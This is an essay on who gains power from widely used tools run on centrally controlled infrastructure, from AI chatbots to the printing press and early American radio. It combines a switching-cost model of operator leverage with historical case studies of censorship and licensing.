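# Broadly accessible tools on centrally controlled infrastructure and who they empower

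## What does it mean to use a tool that someone else controls?

Many everyday tools run on equipment that belongs to somebody else. A phone call needs a telephone company's exchanges, a web search needs a search company's computers, and an AI chatbot needs a data centre. The operator is the party that runs such equipment and can set the terms on which others use it. Printing, radio, the personal computer, the web and the smartphone each reached a very large public, and each time it mattered who ran the underlying presses, transmitters, networks or software. Wide use sometimes gave more power to ordinary people and sometimes to the operators. Companies that offer AI models over the internet have again raised the question of who gains power.

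The owner of a printed book has more control over it than a chatbot user has over an account. The owner can read the book at any hour, lend it, scribble in it or sell it without the publisher knowing or being able to prevent it, and keeps the book if the publisher goes bankrupt. In *From Consumers to Users*, the legal scholar Yochai Benkler (2000) similarly observed that before digital media, copyright holders could profit from some uses of creative works, but nobody could track or physically stop every use in a school essay or a private conversation.

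A chatbot account lets its holder do things that no single book allows, such as getting a lease explained or a computer program written. But the model runs on the company's machines, and the company can change the model, change its price or close the account. A 2025 version of the *Services Agreement* for business customers of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives them the right to use the services during the contract term. OpenAI may update the services. If an update materially reduces what they can do, OpenAI emails the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract on thirty days' notice. The clause doesn't give the customer a way to keep the earlier version.

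People use "empowerment" to mean either access or leverage. Access means being able to use a tool in practice, with the money and skills one has. Leverage means being able to get better terms from another party because one can leave, resist or withhold something it needs. It also matters whom the leverage is over. A tenant who uses a chatbot to draft a sharp legal letter may well gain leverage over the landlord, but gains none over the chatbot company and may come to depend on it.

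### Four meanings of "democratising"

People who talk of "democratising" a technology tend to conflate access with leverage. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues identified four senses in which AI companies use the word.

- Democratising use means making AI easier for a wide range of people to use. Microsoft's stated aim of making AI "accessible to all" belongs here.
- Democratising development means helping more people to build and adapt AI systems. More than 1,000 volunteers, for instance, spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.
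- Democratising profits means spreading the money AI earns, whether by taxation, by philanthropy or by a "Windfall Clause", under which a company binds itself in advance to donate part of any profits above a threshold such as 1% of world output.
- Democratising governance means spreading influence over the decisions themselves, including who may use, build and share AI.

Seger and colleagues treat the use, development and profits of AI as matters of accessibility, and governance as a matter of who decides. Access and governance can conflict, because a public with a real say might vote to restrict access. Sometimes it would have good reason to. An AI tool for discovering drugs, for example, is very useful to a fairly small circle of pharmaceutical researchers, but others could use it to find new toxins. Seger and colleagues also argue that wide access has no inherent value, only the value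 that the people affected would give it. That seems too strong, since someone who gets usable medical advice for the first time is better off whether or not an assembly approved the service. Their distinction between access and governance still holds, though, because a company can offer a product to a billion people and still make every decision about it.

### Wide at one layer, narrow at another

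Many people can use a technology that only a few control, because it has layers. Benkler divided communications into three layers: a physical layer of wires, cables and radio spectrum, a logical layer of software, and a content layer. It helps to split the physical layer into users' equipment and the network that connects it, which makes four layers: equipment, network, software and content.

In the late 1990s, American cable internet customers owned their computers, chose their software and could write whatever they liked, but cable companies restricted what they could do over the network. The two leading services, Time Warner's Roadrunner and @Home, forbade residential customers to run web servers, so a household could browse the whole web but not host a page from home. Benkler noted that cable companies also prohibited streaming video for more than ten minutes. He called people in this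 position consumers, who choose from what others offer, and reserved the word "user" for someone who also reworks information and sends it on.

Someone else can also keep control through software, in which case even owning the object may not help. In a case from 2000, American film studios sued websites that distributed a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs, one purpose of which was to let people play discs on computers running Linux, a free operating system. The court barred the program's distribution and, as Benkler reported, held that merely playing a disc this way would break the law against circumventing encryption. A person could own the disc and the computer and still need permission to watch the film. Owning a copy therefore helps only if it is a *working* copy, one that does its job without anyone else's continuing consent.

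AI has a longer stack. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, divides it into chips, cloud computing, data, foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) and applications. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, from SUERF, a European association for research on money and finance, uses a similar scheme and puts ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the top layer. Competition varies widely between layers. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Further down, three companies held 74% of the world cloud market in 2023, and the chip designer Nvidia held 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. Those shares are three years older than the count of developers and may have changed. AI developers depend on these lower layers because they buy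 the computing power to train and run their models from cloud providers, as an earlier OECD report describes. Someone choosing among dozens of chatbots may therefore be choosing among products that run on the same few companies' infrastructure. The OECD leaves open whether such concentration harms anyone, because that depends on how the companies behave.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. An application programming interface (API) lets software send requests to a model on the operator's computers and get answers back. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run the model on suitable hardware.

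The main difference between an API and a download is that an operator can shut down an API at any time, but parameters are much harder to recall once people have downloaded them. In 2023, Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model to academics and others case by case, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Seger and colleagues record that a week later somebody had leaked them, and they were circulating on a public file-sharing network.

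### Tanks, muskets and power stations

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, an article for the magazine *Tribune* in October 1945, Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is by nature expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. Workshops almost anywhere could make muskets, and he thought this had made the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles came later and were more complicated, but scores of countries could still produce them and smugglers could move them easily. After that, he argued, every advance favoured the state over the individual and the industrial country over the poor one. He counted five states able to wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and three by 1945.

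Orwell offered this as a tendency, with exceptions, and said that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" only so long as nobody has an answer to it. He asked how hard the bomb was to *manufacture*, and that question is the part of his argument that applies best to other tools. A tool can be easy to use but hard to make. Great numbers of conscripts drove tanks in the Second World War, and driving one gave them no power over the governments that built them.

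The political theorist Langdon Winner extended this kind of argument from weapons to technologies in general. Jay Stanley's essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025), describes Winner's best-known comparison, between nuclear and solar power. Nuclear power is large, complex and dangerous, so it calls for hierarchy, tight security and central control. Solar power works at small scale, requires less expertise and cannot fail catastrophically, which makes it more compatible with decentralised and democratic arrangements.

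"More compatible" is much weaker than "inherently", and Stanley gives reasons to prefer it. Soviet dissidents used photocopiers to spread forbidden texts, but a manufacturer can build in a hidden mark that traces each copy to a machine. Broadcast television suits despotic government, but independent ownership and free-speech law can neutralise much of the danger. An authoritarian state could run solar farms. The design of a particular system and the rules around it can counteract whatever political tendency the technology has.

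Stanley also asked Orwell's question about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In late 2022 they seemed to him like tanks. By August 2025 he found the answer much less clear, because more organisations could build them, open models could plausibly reach the top tier, and smaller versions could do useful work on a person's own computer. These changes affect how many parties can make the tool and whether a user can hold a copy, but they didn't make chatbots any easier to talk to. This suggests that it is more useful to consider such features separately than to classify whole technologies as tanks or muskets.

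### The price of leaving

Leverage also depends on what people can do when the terms get worse. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* distinguishes two responses to a declining firm or organisation: exit, which means leaving it, and voice, which means trying to change it from within by complaint, protest or vote. Hirschman later wrote that he had assumed exit generally required no sacrifice, except where loyalty held people back, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. The assumption about exit is often wrong for a tool that runs on someone else's infrastructure.

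Economists call the cost of exit a switching cost. *Switching Costs* (Shapiro and Varian, 1998) defines it as the money equivalent of the inconvenience of changing provider. It covers whatever the user loses by moving, such as fees, time spent learning a new system, stored data, and contacts who stay behind. The user's outside option also matters, meaning the best alternative they have if they refuse or lose the present operator.

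Together they give a simple measure of how exposed a user is. Let v1 be the value a user gets from the present tool and p1 its price. Let v2 and p2 be the value and price of the best alternative, and s the switching cost. Staying is worth v1 − p1. Leaving is worth v2 − p2 − s. Now suppose the operator worsens the deal by an amount d, which could be a higher price, more advertising or a poorer service, all expressed in money. The user stays as long as

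v1 − p1 − d ≥ v2 − p2 − s

and so the most the operator can take before the user leaves is

d = (v1 − p1) − (v2 − p2) + s.

We can call this the operator's margin. For example, a tool might be worth 100 at a price of 20, and an alternative might be worth 70 at a price of 10.

| Situation | Gain from staying (v1 − p1) | Outside option (v2 − p2) | Switching cost (s) | Operator's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
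| An alternative exists, and moving is costly | 80 | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| An alternative exists, and moving is free | 80 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| No alternative exists, and moving is free | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The user starts with the same gain of 80 in every row, so access is identical, but leverage differs. With these numbers, removing the switching cost reduces the user's exposure by 30, while losing the alternative increases it by 60, so the right to move one's data is worth little to a user who has no other service to move it to. If the tool improves until it is worth 150 and nothing else changes, the user is better off by 50, but the operator's margin also grows by 50, so better access can weaken the user's leverage.

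The margin is a ceiling, and operators often stay below it because they worry about their reputation, regulators or putting off new customers. The quantities also have to cover the same period, since a user pays s once and p1 every month. *Lock In*, a teaching text from Dartmouth's business school, uses present value to do this in a telephone example. If changing long-distance carrier costs a customer $100, the present carrier can charge more than its rivals until the extra payments add up to $99 in present value. The rival services are equally good in that example, so everything in the formula cancels except s. Firms expect this later income, and *Lock In* describes introductory offers as a common way to get customers locked in first. Customers have therefore already received some of what the operator later takes, in the form of a discount, though they may not have foreseen the later price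 when they accepted it.

Voice changes how the two sides divide the margin. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, builds a game-theoretic model on Hirschman's book. In the model, exit causes a loss, and leaders can prevent it by choosing a suitable policy. Members who have a say in setting policy must give something up to get it, but they receive a share of the surplus from avoiding exit. Applied loosely to the first row of the table, this means users could lose the whole 50 if they had no voice but would keep part of it if they had some. Seger's democratised governance is a form of voice in this sense, and voice is more effective when the people using it could also leave.

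### One user and many

A user who can leave freely still has very little bargaining power if the operator has a million others. Suppose a million people pay 20 each and the operator raises the price to 25. If one person leaves, the operator loses 20 but collects almost 5 million more from everyone else. Leaving aside the cost of serving users, the increase loses money only if more than 200,000 people leave, a fifth of the total. Individual departures give the operator a financial reason to reverse the increase only when they add up to more than that.

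Getting 200,000 people to leave is hard. Each person who leaves bears the burden of switching, while everyone benefits from any improvement the departures bring about, including those who stayed. Nobody wants to be the first to move to an empty network, either. A group that moves together brings many of its contacts along, so switching is easier for its members than it would be alone.

Users have one protection that requires no organising. If an operator must offer everyone the same terms, users who could easily leave protect those who couldn't, because they would leave if the operator raised the price to what captive users would pay. Dartmouth's telephone company can collect its $99 only because, by assumption, it can charge different groups different fees. An operator that can tell its users apart can push each one close to the worst terms that user would accept.

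### Six features to compare

Six features of a tool determine most of the quantities above, and they apply to a printing press as well as to a chatbot.

Owning a working copy comes first because it gives the user an alternative that no operator can withdraw. Suppose the user in the example also owned a slightly worse version, worth 90 and costing 15 to run, and could switch to it at no cost. The operator's margin would drop to 5.

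Users also have more leverage over whoever controls a tool when they can produce as well as receive. People who only receive can withhold little beyond their money and attention. Those who also produce supply what attracts everyone else, and they can contact one another to arrange to leave together. But an author or a shopkeeper who has built an audience on one network also has more to lose by leaving it.

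The number of independent operators determines how good the alternatives are. Their independence matters as much as their number, as with the chatbots discussed earlier that rent from the same cloud companies. A market with many sellers may also have a single gatekeeper, meaning an operator, guild or state body whose permission others need to reach users or use the tool.

Selective exclusion is an operator's ability to identify a single user and shut that user out. An operator with this ability can silence one critic without anyone else noticing. Otherwise, it would have to cut off the whole public, which is expensive and conspicuous. Stanley compares the power a few AI companies might hold to that of credit card companies, which have blocked payments by sexually oriented businesses and by journalists whom government officials disliked.

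An operator may also be able to change or withdraw the tool after people have come to rely on it. Switching usually gets harder with use, as data piles up and habits set, so the initial terms are a poor guide to the terms in the fifth year. Five business days is ample time for a firm that signed up last week to decide whether to leave, but very little for one that has spent a year building its products around the service.

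The last feature is the law that binds the operator. A duty to serve all comers limits exclusion, a duty to let customers take their data with them lowers s, and a price cap limits d directly. Law can also help the operator, as it did when the film studios won their case over DVDs. A government can use the law to make an operator hand over records or cut somebody off, and it can demand more of an operator that can see and control more.

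## When could rulers and guilds control the printing press?

Johannes Gutenberg built the first European press with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. According to the economist Jared Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2012), 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press by 1500, and printers had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years. Buyers owned their books, so an official who wanted to confiscate a copy had to find it first. But hardly any readers owned a press. People who wanted to publish needed a printer, and the printer often needed permission from a ruler or a guild.

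### What it took to run a press

Gutenberg financed his workshop with two loans of 800 guilders from Johann Fust, a Mainz businessman, and lost much of the workshop when Fust sued him in 1455. The wooden press was one of the cheaper items. A shop also needed large quantities of metal type, and only a few early printers knew how to mix the alloy. Paper was usually the largest expense in an edition, and the printer had to buy it before selling any copies.

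Running a press therefore took capital, skill and some education. Rubin describes many early printers as former priests or university professors who moved where demand for books was highest. The economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold explain in an article for the London School of Economics that books were extremely costly to trade between cities, and many cities had a single printing firm with a local monopoly. An author could offer to pay for an edition, but a printer was generally free to refuse.

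Most people encountered print only as buyers, readers or listeners. Pedlars called out titles to attract customers, and a typical religious pamphlet ran to about eight pages, short enough to read aloud in a public place and small enough to hide. Print reached many more people than could read, but very few people could produce it. A ruler who wanted to control printing had only a handful of workshops to watch in any one city, and their heavy equipment was hard to move quickly.

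### Four methods of control

Authorities could intervene before or after a book was published, a distinction that Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* traces in Church law. Under a licensing system, a printer submits a text and prints it only if it is approved. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) recounts that Pope Leo X tried this in 1515, when he forbade the publication of any book without the Church's consent. Licensing can stop a text before any copies exist, but only if printers submit their texts or fear the consequences of not doing so.

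A guild monopoly restricted who could print. Guild members had their own reason to hunt down illegal presses, which took their customers, but much less reason to turn away a profitable book that a bishop disliked.

Lists of banned books covered works already in circulation, including imports. These bans were the closest authorities came to withdrawing books that people already relied on, but enforcing them was laborious because someone had to search shops, ports and houses for copies.

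Finally, authorities could punish printers with fines, prison, confiscation or death. But they had to know who had printed a text, and printers of dangerous pamphlets often left their names off or invented a false name and city. Punishment could silence a known author or printer, but authorities had no comparable way to stop a particular reader from getting printed texts.

### London's printers and the Crown

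In 1557 Queen Mary I granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, bookbinders and booksellers. The charter allowed only the Company's members and people with a separate royal licence to print for sale in England. Under the Company's rules, members had to get a licence from its wardens and enter the title in a register, after which no other member could print it. Robert Caley paid a four-shilling fine that December for printing a book without the wardens' licence. The Company could also search houses for seditious or heretical books, according to Shakespeare Documented's *Worshipful Company of Stationers and Newspaper Makers*.

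Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, gives several reasons to doubt that the Crown simply granted the printers a monopoly in exchange for censorship. The printers had been asking for a charter since at least 1542. Mary I complained of heresy in the preamble, but her Protestant successor, Elizabeth I, confirmed the charter in almost the same words, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine. Elizabeth gave the job of licensing books to a church commission, yet only about 50 of the 1,600 titles in the Company's register between 1557 and 1571 carry an official licence.

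Deazley therefore calls Tudor censorship ad hoc and reactive. This fits the early decades better than the later ones, because the share of registered titles with church approval rose from 3% in the 1560s to 42% in the 1580s. Throughout, the Crown relied heavily on punishment. Elizabeth issued eleven proclamations against particular works, and in 1581 Parliament set the death penalty for writing or printing seditious attacks on her. The historian Cyndia Clegg estimates that between 1603 and 1625 the authorities tried to suppress, or to punish the makers of, fewer than 1% of the books that English presses issued. The low figure could mean that control was lax, or that printers had learned which manuscripts to refuse.

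The Stationers' Company controlled the trade much more consistently than it controlled opinion. A member's right to a title lasted forever. Authors who didn't belong to the Company couldn't hold one, so they had little claim on later profits. In 1586 the Star Chamber, a royal court, backed these arrangements with a decree. Deazley (2008) describes it in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*. The decree prohibited any book that breached a statute, a royal grant or the Company's own ordinances.

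Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and pamphlets multiplied during the civil war that followed, despite a new licensing order in 1643. After the monarchy returned, the Licensing Act of 1662 restored the system by statute. It confined printing to London, York and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, and aimed to reduce the number of master printers in London to twenty. Bishops licensed theology, judges licensed law, and secretaries of state licensed history and politics. Printers had to put their names on their books, and royal messengers could search for unlicensed ones. In the 1680s the Crown also sought control of the Stationers' Company. According to the company, Charles II reissued charters that gave the king power over the appointment of senior officials, and William and Mary reversed this change after the revolution of 1688.

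The Licensing Act was temporary, so Parliament had to keep renewing it. It lapsed in 1679 during a crisis over the royal succession, came back in 1685, and ended for good in 1695, when the House of Commons refused to renew it. MPs gave mostly practical reasons, objecting that the Company could extort money from publishers, that imported books sat at the customs house until they went mouldy, and that officials could search private houses. The philosopher John Locke had sent an allied MP similar complaints about the Company's monopoly on editions of classical authors. Locke also argued that people should be as free to print as to speak, but the Commons put little emphasis on that argument.

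Politics also helped end licensing. Whigs and Tories, the two rival parties, had each seen the other's licensers at work, and Parliament ran out of time to pass a replacement bill. Ministers could still prosecute printers for seditious libel after publication, so they kept some power over the press. Printers soon set up in provincial towns, and by 1702 London had a daily newspaper. The Company lost the legal backing for its perpetual rights and lobbied for a substitute. In 1710 Parliament passed the Statute of Anne, which gave authors a copyright for a limited term.

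### Reprinting next door

The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of German-speaking Europe, had no central city like London. Hundreds of princes, bishops and self-governing cities ruled their own territories. In 1521 Emperor Charles V banned the writings of Martin Luther, the monk whose attack on Church abuses had begun the Protestant Reformation in 1517. But the emperor depended on local rulers to enforce the ban, and Luther's prince, Frederick of Saxony, protected him.

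A ban was already late by then, because Luther's 30 publications had sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Few of those copies travelled far. Rubin explains that transport was expensive and no copyright prevented reprinting, so a printer in another city would typically buy one copy and set the text again. To suppress a pamphlet, the emperor needed cooperation from every territory with a press.

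Duke George, who ruled the part of Saxony around Leipzig, enforced a ban on Luther's writings. In 1524 the city council told him that Leipzig's printers faced ruin because customers wanted those writings and wouldn't buy Catholic pamphlets. Some of the business moved to presses in Frederick's neighboring territory. Duke George could still punish printers from elsewhere, and in 1527 he had Hans Hergot, a printer from Nuremberg, beheaded in Leipzig for distributing a radical tract.

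### How much difference did the press make?

Rubin found that, in the raw data, cities with presses converted to Protestantism slightly less often than cities without them. But printers had gone to large cities, university towns and bishops' seats, where the Church was a good customer and also a powerful opponent of reform. A simple comparison therefore mixes the influence of the press with the influence of the Church.

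Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz to separate them. Early printers had learned the trade from Gutenberg's circle, and printing spread outward from Mainz, so closer cities were more likely to have a press by 1500. If distance from Mainz had no other bearing on religion, the differences in printing that it explains can be treated somewhat like those created by an experiment. Rubin first used distance and other characteristics to predict which cities would have a press, then tested whether the predicted presses were associated with Protestantism. The analysis also accounted for population, universities, bishops, political status and distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli worked.

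The estimates below show how many percentage points likelier a city was to be Protestant if it had a press by 1500.

| Year | Adjusting for city characteristics only | Also using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | no clear effect | 52.1 |
| 1560 | 9.4 | 43.6 |
| 1600 | 11.0 | 28.7 |

The journal version of *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014) put the effect for 1600 at 29 points or more. Rubin attributes the very large difference between the two columns to ordinary adjustments missing some of the Church's influence, which attracted presses and slowed conversion. That is plausible, and distance from Mainz doesn't predict which cities had bishops or political independence. But the larger estimates hold only if nothing else that favoured reform spread outward from the same part of the Rhineland. An alternative statistical method gave weaker results, and its estimate for 1600 was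 negative and indistinguishable from zero. Early presses probably helped the Reformation spread at first, but how much they helped is much less certain.

Dittmar and Seabold examined how many printers a city had, a more direct measure of the number of independent operators. In *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, they found that printers in German-speaking cities produced more Protestant material where more firms were competing in 1517. Printers could have gathered where people already wanted such books, but printers' deaths help separate the effect of competition from that of existing demand. In *New media, competition and growth*, Dittmar followed more than 7,000 firms in over 300 cities between 1454 and 1600. When an owner died prematurely, that firm's output fell sharply, but new firms entered the city and competition rose and stayed higher. Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism*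 (2019) adds that collusion between print shops collapsed at the same time.

In their LSE article, Dittmar and Seabold report that competition among printers still drove the spread of radical ideas in an analysis that relied on chance changes in competition, such as a printer's death, which presumably had little to do with a city's religious mood. One additional printer also lowered local book prices by 25%. Firms that could no longer compete on price alone looked for something different to sell, such as Protestant books. A second printer in town also gave an author with an unpopular message someone else to turn to if the first refused.

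Historians were debating the role of the press long before economists measured it. Elizabeth Eisenstein gave printing a central part in the Reformation. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin also thought printing hugely important, but they called the idea that it had produced the Reformation "ridiculous". Preachers carried the message to people who couldn't read, and some town councillors wanted Church property. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that print was crucial in Luther's Germany but question whether the German pattern applied elsewhere. In England, for instance, Henry VIII broke with Rome by royal decision. A press could supply arguments for reform, but their effect depended a good deal on whether anyone locally had the power to act on them.

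### Italy under the Index

Italy was divided into many states too, so political fragmentation can't fully explain Germany's freer press. Comino, Galasso and Graziano's *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* describes how Venice, a major centre of printing, had very little censorship until 1547, when a shift in the European balance of power drew the republic closer to the papacy. Cooperation between rulers and the Church then made neighbouring states less useful as refuges from censorship.

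In 1559 Pope Paul IV issued the first long Roman list of prohibited books, the Index. The Council of Trent, a gathering of Catholic leaders, produced a revised version in 1564. One part banned all past and future works by certain heretics, another banned particular works by authors still within the Church, and a third dealt with anonymous books. The Inquisition, the Church's system of courts against heresy, enforced the lists, and readers who kept banned books risked excommunication and the loss of property. *Freedom of the Press?*, by Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, shows that the censors' targets went well beyond Protestants. In 1616 the Church condemned Copernicus's work on the movement of the Earth, more than eighty years after Pope Clement VII heard about the theory and liked it.

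In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) tried to measure the damage done by censorship. They collected the names of scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, counted their publications in modern library catalogues, and checked which of them appeared in the Index. The median published scholar had 93 publications in 1470–1539 and 27 in 1680–1749, while the median for Europe went from 53 to 51. At first the censored authors were far more prolific than the rest, but the gap later narrowed.

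Because the decline could have had other causes, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model in which each generation of authors learns from the books it can find. Printers choose between conformist and non-conformist work, depending on which looks better. If censors remove some non-conformist books, later authors have less to learn from, their own non-conformist work gets worse, and printers turn to conformist work. Removing a modest share of books can therefore have a large effect over several generations. The model fit the data best with a censorship rate of 18%. In the model, the share of non-conformist authors fell from 52% to 29%, whereas without censorship it would have risen to 62%.

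By one estimate, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher without censorship. The difference in actual publications would be larger. For a scholar with 27 publications, a 43% higher logarithm means a total of about 110. About half of the effect came from talent moving into safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, gave up mathematics for canon law. Italy's falling incomes had about a quarter as much effect as censorship.

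These results depend on the model, since nobody can observe an Italy without the Index. The publication counts include editions published after an author's death, so they partly measure lasting fame. The model roughly reproduced the gap between censored and uncensored authors without having been fitted to it, which is evidence in its favour. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2022) used a different approach and reached a compatible conclusion, that censorship helped the Church quell dissent but deprived it of creative minds. Enforcement was generally weaker outside Italy, with Spain the main exception, and printers elsewhere supplied some of what the censors had banned.

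### Permission in Istanbul

Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in the Ottoman capital by the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. Yet Muslims there had no authorised press for Arabic script, which they used to write Turkish, until 1727, when Sultan Ahmed III, with the support of the empire's chief religious authority, allowed a Hungarian-born official named İbrahim Müteferrika to print in it. The permission excluded the Qur'an and other religious works, which were much of what people most wanted to read. Müteferrika published 17 titles, beginning with a dictionary in 1729. After he died in 1745, the press was mostly idle until the 1780s.

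Many accounts attribute the delay to a ban on printing, on pain of death, by Sultan Bayezid II in 1485. No copy of the decree has been found, and the story rests on later European reports. Other explanations are at least as credible. Copyists already supplied the market and had incomes to protect, scholars valued texts that a teacher had passed on by hand, and the joined letters of Arabic script required many more pieces of type than Latin script. Müteferrika also had unsold stock when he died, which suggests demand was limited. A single authorised press gave the sultan a great deal of control, but it is hard to say how many people would have opened others if they could.

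### Who gained from printing?

Printing increased readers' access to information more than their leverage, although popular accounts credit it with setting individuals free. Low-cost printing, as Brookings puts it, "picked the lock" on information that the powerful had kept to themselves. According to the LSE article, book prices, adjusted for content and quality, fell by 1.7% a year for over a century, or by more than four-fifths in a hundred years. *Language, Knowledge, and Growth*, by Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, documents that the share of European titles in everyday languages instead of Latin rose from around 30% in 1500 to almost 60% in 1600. A reader could now compare a priest's teaching with a printed Bible, but when a town council adopted the Reformation, it generally did so for everyone, including people who preferred the old church.

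Printing gave authors a much larger audience, but under the London system they had few rights over what they wrote. Some scholars did better as employees. Before printing, the median professor at an Italian university earned about the same as a skilled worker. Salaries rose sharply after printing spread, and Dittmar found that professors of science got the largest increases. A professor who became known through print could attract offers from several universities, which gave them bargaining power.

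Printers made the most money where they had privileges or few rivals. The University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation* describes how Christophe Plantin of Antwerp published more than forty editions of a single approved prayer book for the Catholic market. Printers also bore most of the physical risk when a text offended somebody powerful. Princes and the Church were among their early customers. The Church used presses for ordinances, indulgences and propaganda. Rulers who broke with Rome gained property and authority that the Church had held.

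*The Information Age and the Printing Press* (Dewar, 1998) makes a stronger version of the popular claim, that societies which regulated printing suffered compared with those that didn't. Italy fits that claim fairly well, but Britain doesn't. England had a printing monopoly throughout 1610–1679 and official licensing for most of that period. Yet in Blasutto and de la Croix's data, the median published scholar in Great Britain and Ireland had 210 publications in those years, against 40 in Italy.

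## Did radio empower its listeners or those who controlled the transmitters?

In radio's first years a teenager could build both a transmitter and a receiver at home, whereas a printing press needed an expensive workshop. Early sets sent Morse code. In 1904 two eighth-grade pupils in Boston presented a station with a range of eight miles in a hobby magazine, and the next year New York's Electro Importing Company was selling a complete outfit with a transmitter and a receiver. White's *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)* cites an estimate of at least 800 amateur stations in Chicago by 1910. None needed a licence, because the United States had no law on amateur transmitters until 1912.

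### From sending to receiving

The amateurs owned their equipment and could reach one another directly, but they shared the air with ships, commercial companies and the navy. When operators at the Boston naval station complained of interference, some amateurs told them to "beat it". Chicago's amateurs tried to police themselves with a rule warning that anyone who interfered with commercial stations might find their antennas missing.

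The sinking of the *Titanic* in April 1912 added to the pressure for regulation. That August, Congress passed a law that required licences for transmitters and confined most amateurs to wavelengths of 200 metres and below, which had a limited range. Many people later believed that officials had meant to end the hobby. White doubts it, because Hugo Gernsback, who founded the Electro Importing Company and championed the amateurs, claimed credit for the 200-metre idea, and the hobby kept growing. Amateurs got round the short range by passing messages from station to station. In February 1916 they relayed one from Iowa to both coasts and delivered it to the president and 37 state governors. Their network had no central operator, but it depended on the government's permission, and when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the government shut down every amateur station.

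Broadcasting took off after November 1920, when the Pittsburgh station KDKA, set up by the manufacturer Westinghouse, read out election results to anyone with a receiver. Most households that took up radio after that could only listen. The Federal Radio Commission's *Second Annual Report* (1928) gives a survey estimate of nearly 12 million receivers and an audience of more than 40 million. The United States had 698 licensed broadcasting stations in mid-1927, or roughly one for every 17,000 receivers.

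Owning a receiver gave listeners some independence. A transmitter reaches every set in range, so a station couldn't tell who was listening or shut out one household. But a radio, unlike a book, is useless without a station, and the station could change its transmissions overnight.

### Who could have a licence

The 1912 law didn't anticipate broadcasting. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*, one court ruled in 1923 that the secretary of commerce had to license anyone who met the law's requirements, and another ruled in 1926 that the secretary couldn't add conditions to a licence. Stations could then choose their own frequencies, power and hours, and they drowned one another out. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created the Federal Radio Commission and allowed it to license a station only if doing so would serve the "public interest,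 convenience, or necessity".

The Act allowed licences of up to three years, but the commission first issued them for 60 days and then mostly extended them by a month or two at a time. It had no power to censor programmes, and stations had to treat rival candidates for office equally. Still, on the renewal forms due in January 1928, stations had to answer questions about their advertising, network ties and the nature of their programmes. Unlike printers in England, whose works licensers had judged one text at a time, American stations had to keep renewing their right to broadcast at all.

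In 1928 the commission moved to reduce the number of stations. General Order 32 required 164 of them, almost a quarter of the total, to show that their continued operation would serve the public. The hearings took place in Washington, although 91 of the stations were in the Midwest. Eighty-one stations escaped any penalty and 62 went off the air. Of those 62, the commission turned down 26, another 32 defaulted, and four surrendered their licences. Of the remaining 21, the commission cut the power of 12, put four on probation and let five continue by merging with other stations.

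General Order 40, issued that August, rearranged the remaining stations. It reserved 40 "clear" channels, eight in each of five regions, for stations powerful enough to reach distant rural listeners without interference. Two or three stations generally had to share each of another 35 channels, broadcasting at no more than 1,000 watts apiece. Of 24 clear-channel stations that the commission created, 21 were affiliates of the national networks, which supplied the same programmes to stations across the country.

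The Federal Radio Commission denied favouring the networks and pointed out that many stations had joined one only after receiving a good assignment. WEBC in Superior, Wisconsin, for example, got a temporary increase in power so that President Coolidge could hear it at his summer home, and joined a network soon afterwards. The denial may well be accurate, but the commission chose stations partly for the quality of their equipment, which favoured owners with money. Stations could appeal in court, but in 1938 one expert called their chances of success "infinitesimal".

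### Coase's alternative

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that preventing interference had never required this kind of licensing. In a passage reprinted by Essential Scholars (2023), a series on influential economists, he imagines a field where one person plants a crop, another builds a house on top of it, and a third tears down the house to park cars. The result would be chaos because nobody owned the field. Coase thought the same was true of radio frequencies. According to *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003), he proposed that the government should have defined rights to the spectrum and auctioned them.

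*The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, by the economist Thomas Hazlett, describes the Oak Leaves decision of 1926, in which an American court established private property rights in spectrum under common law. Congress passed the Radio Act the following year. It didn't permit auctions of wireless licences until 1993, and even then it left out radio and television licences, as Hazlett notes in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*.

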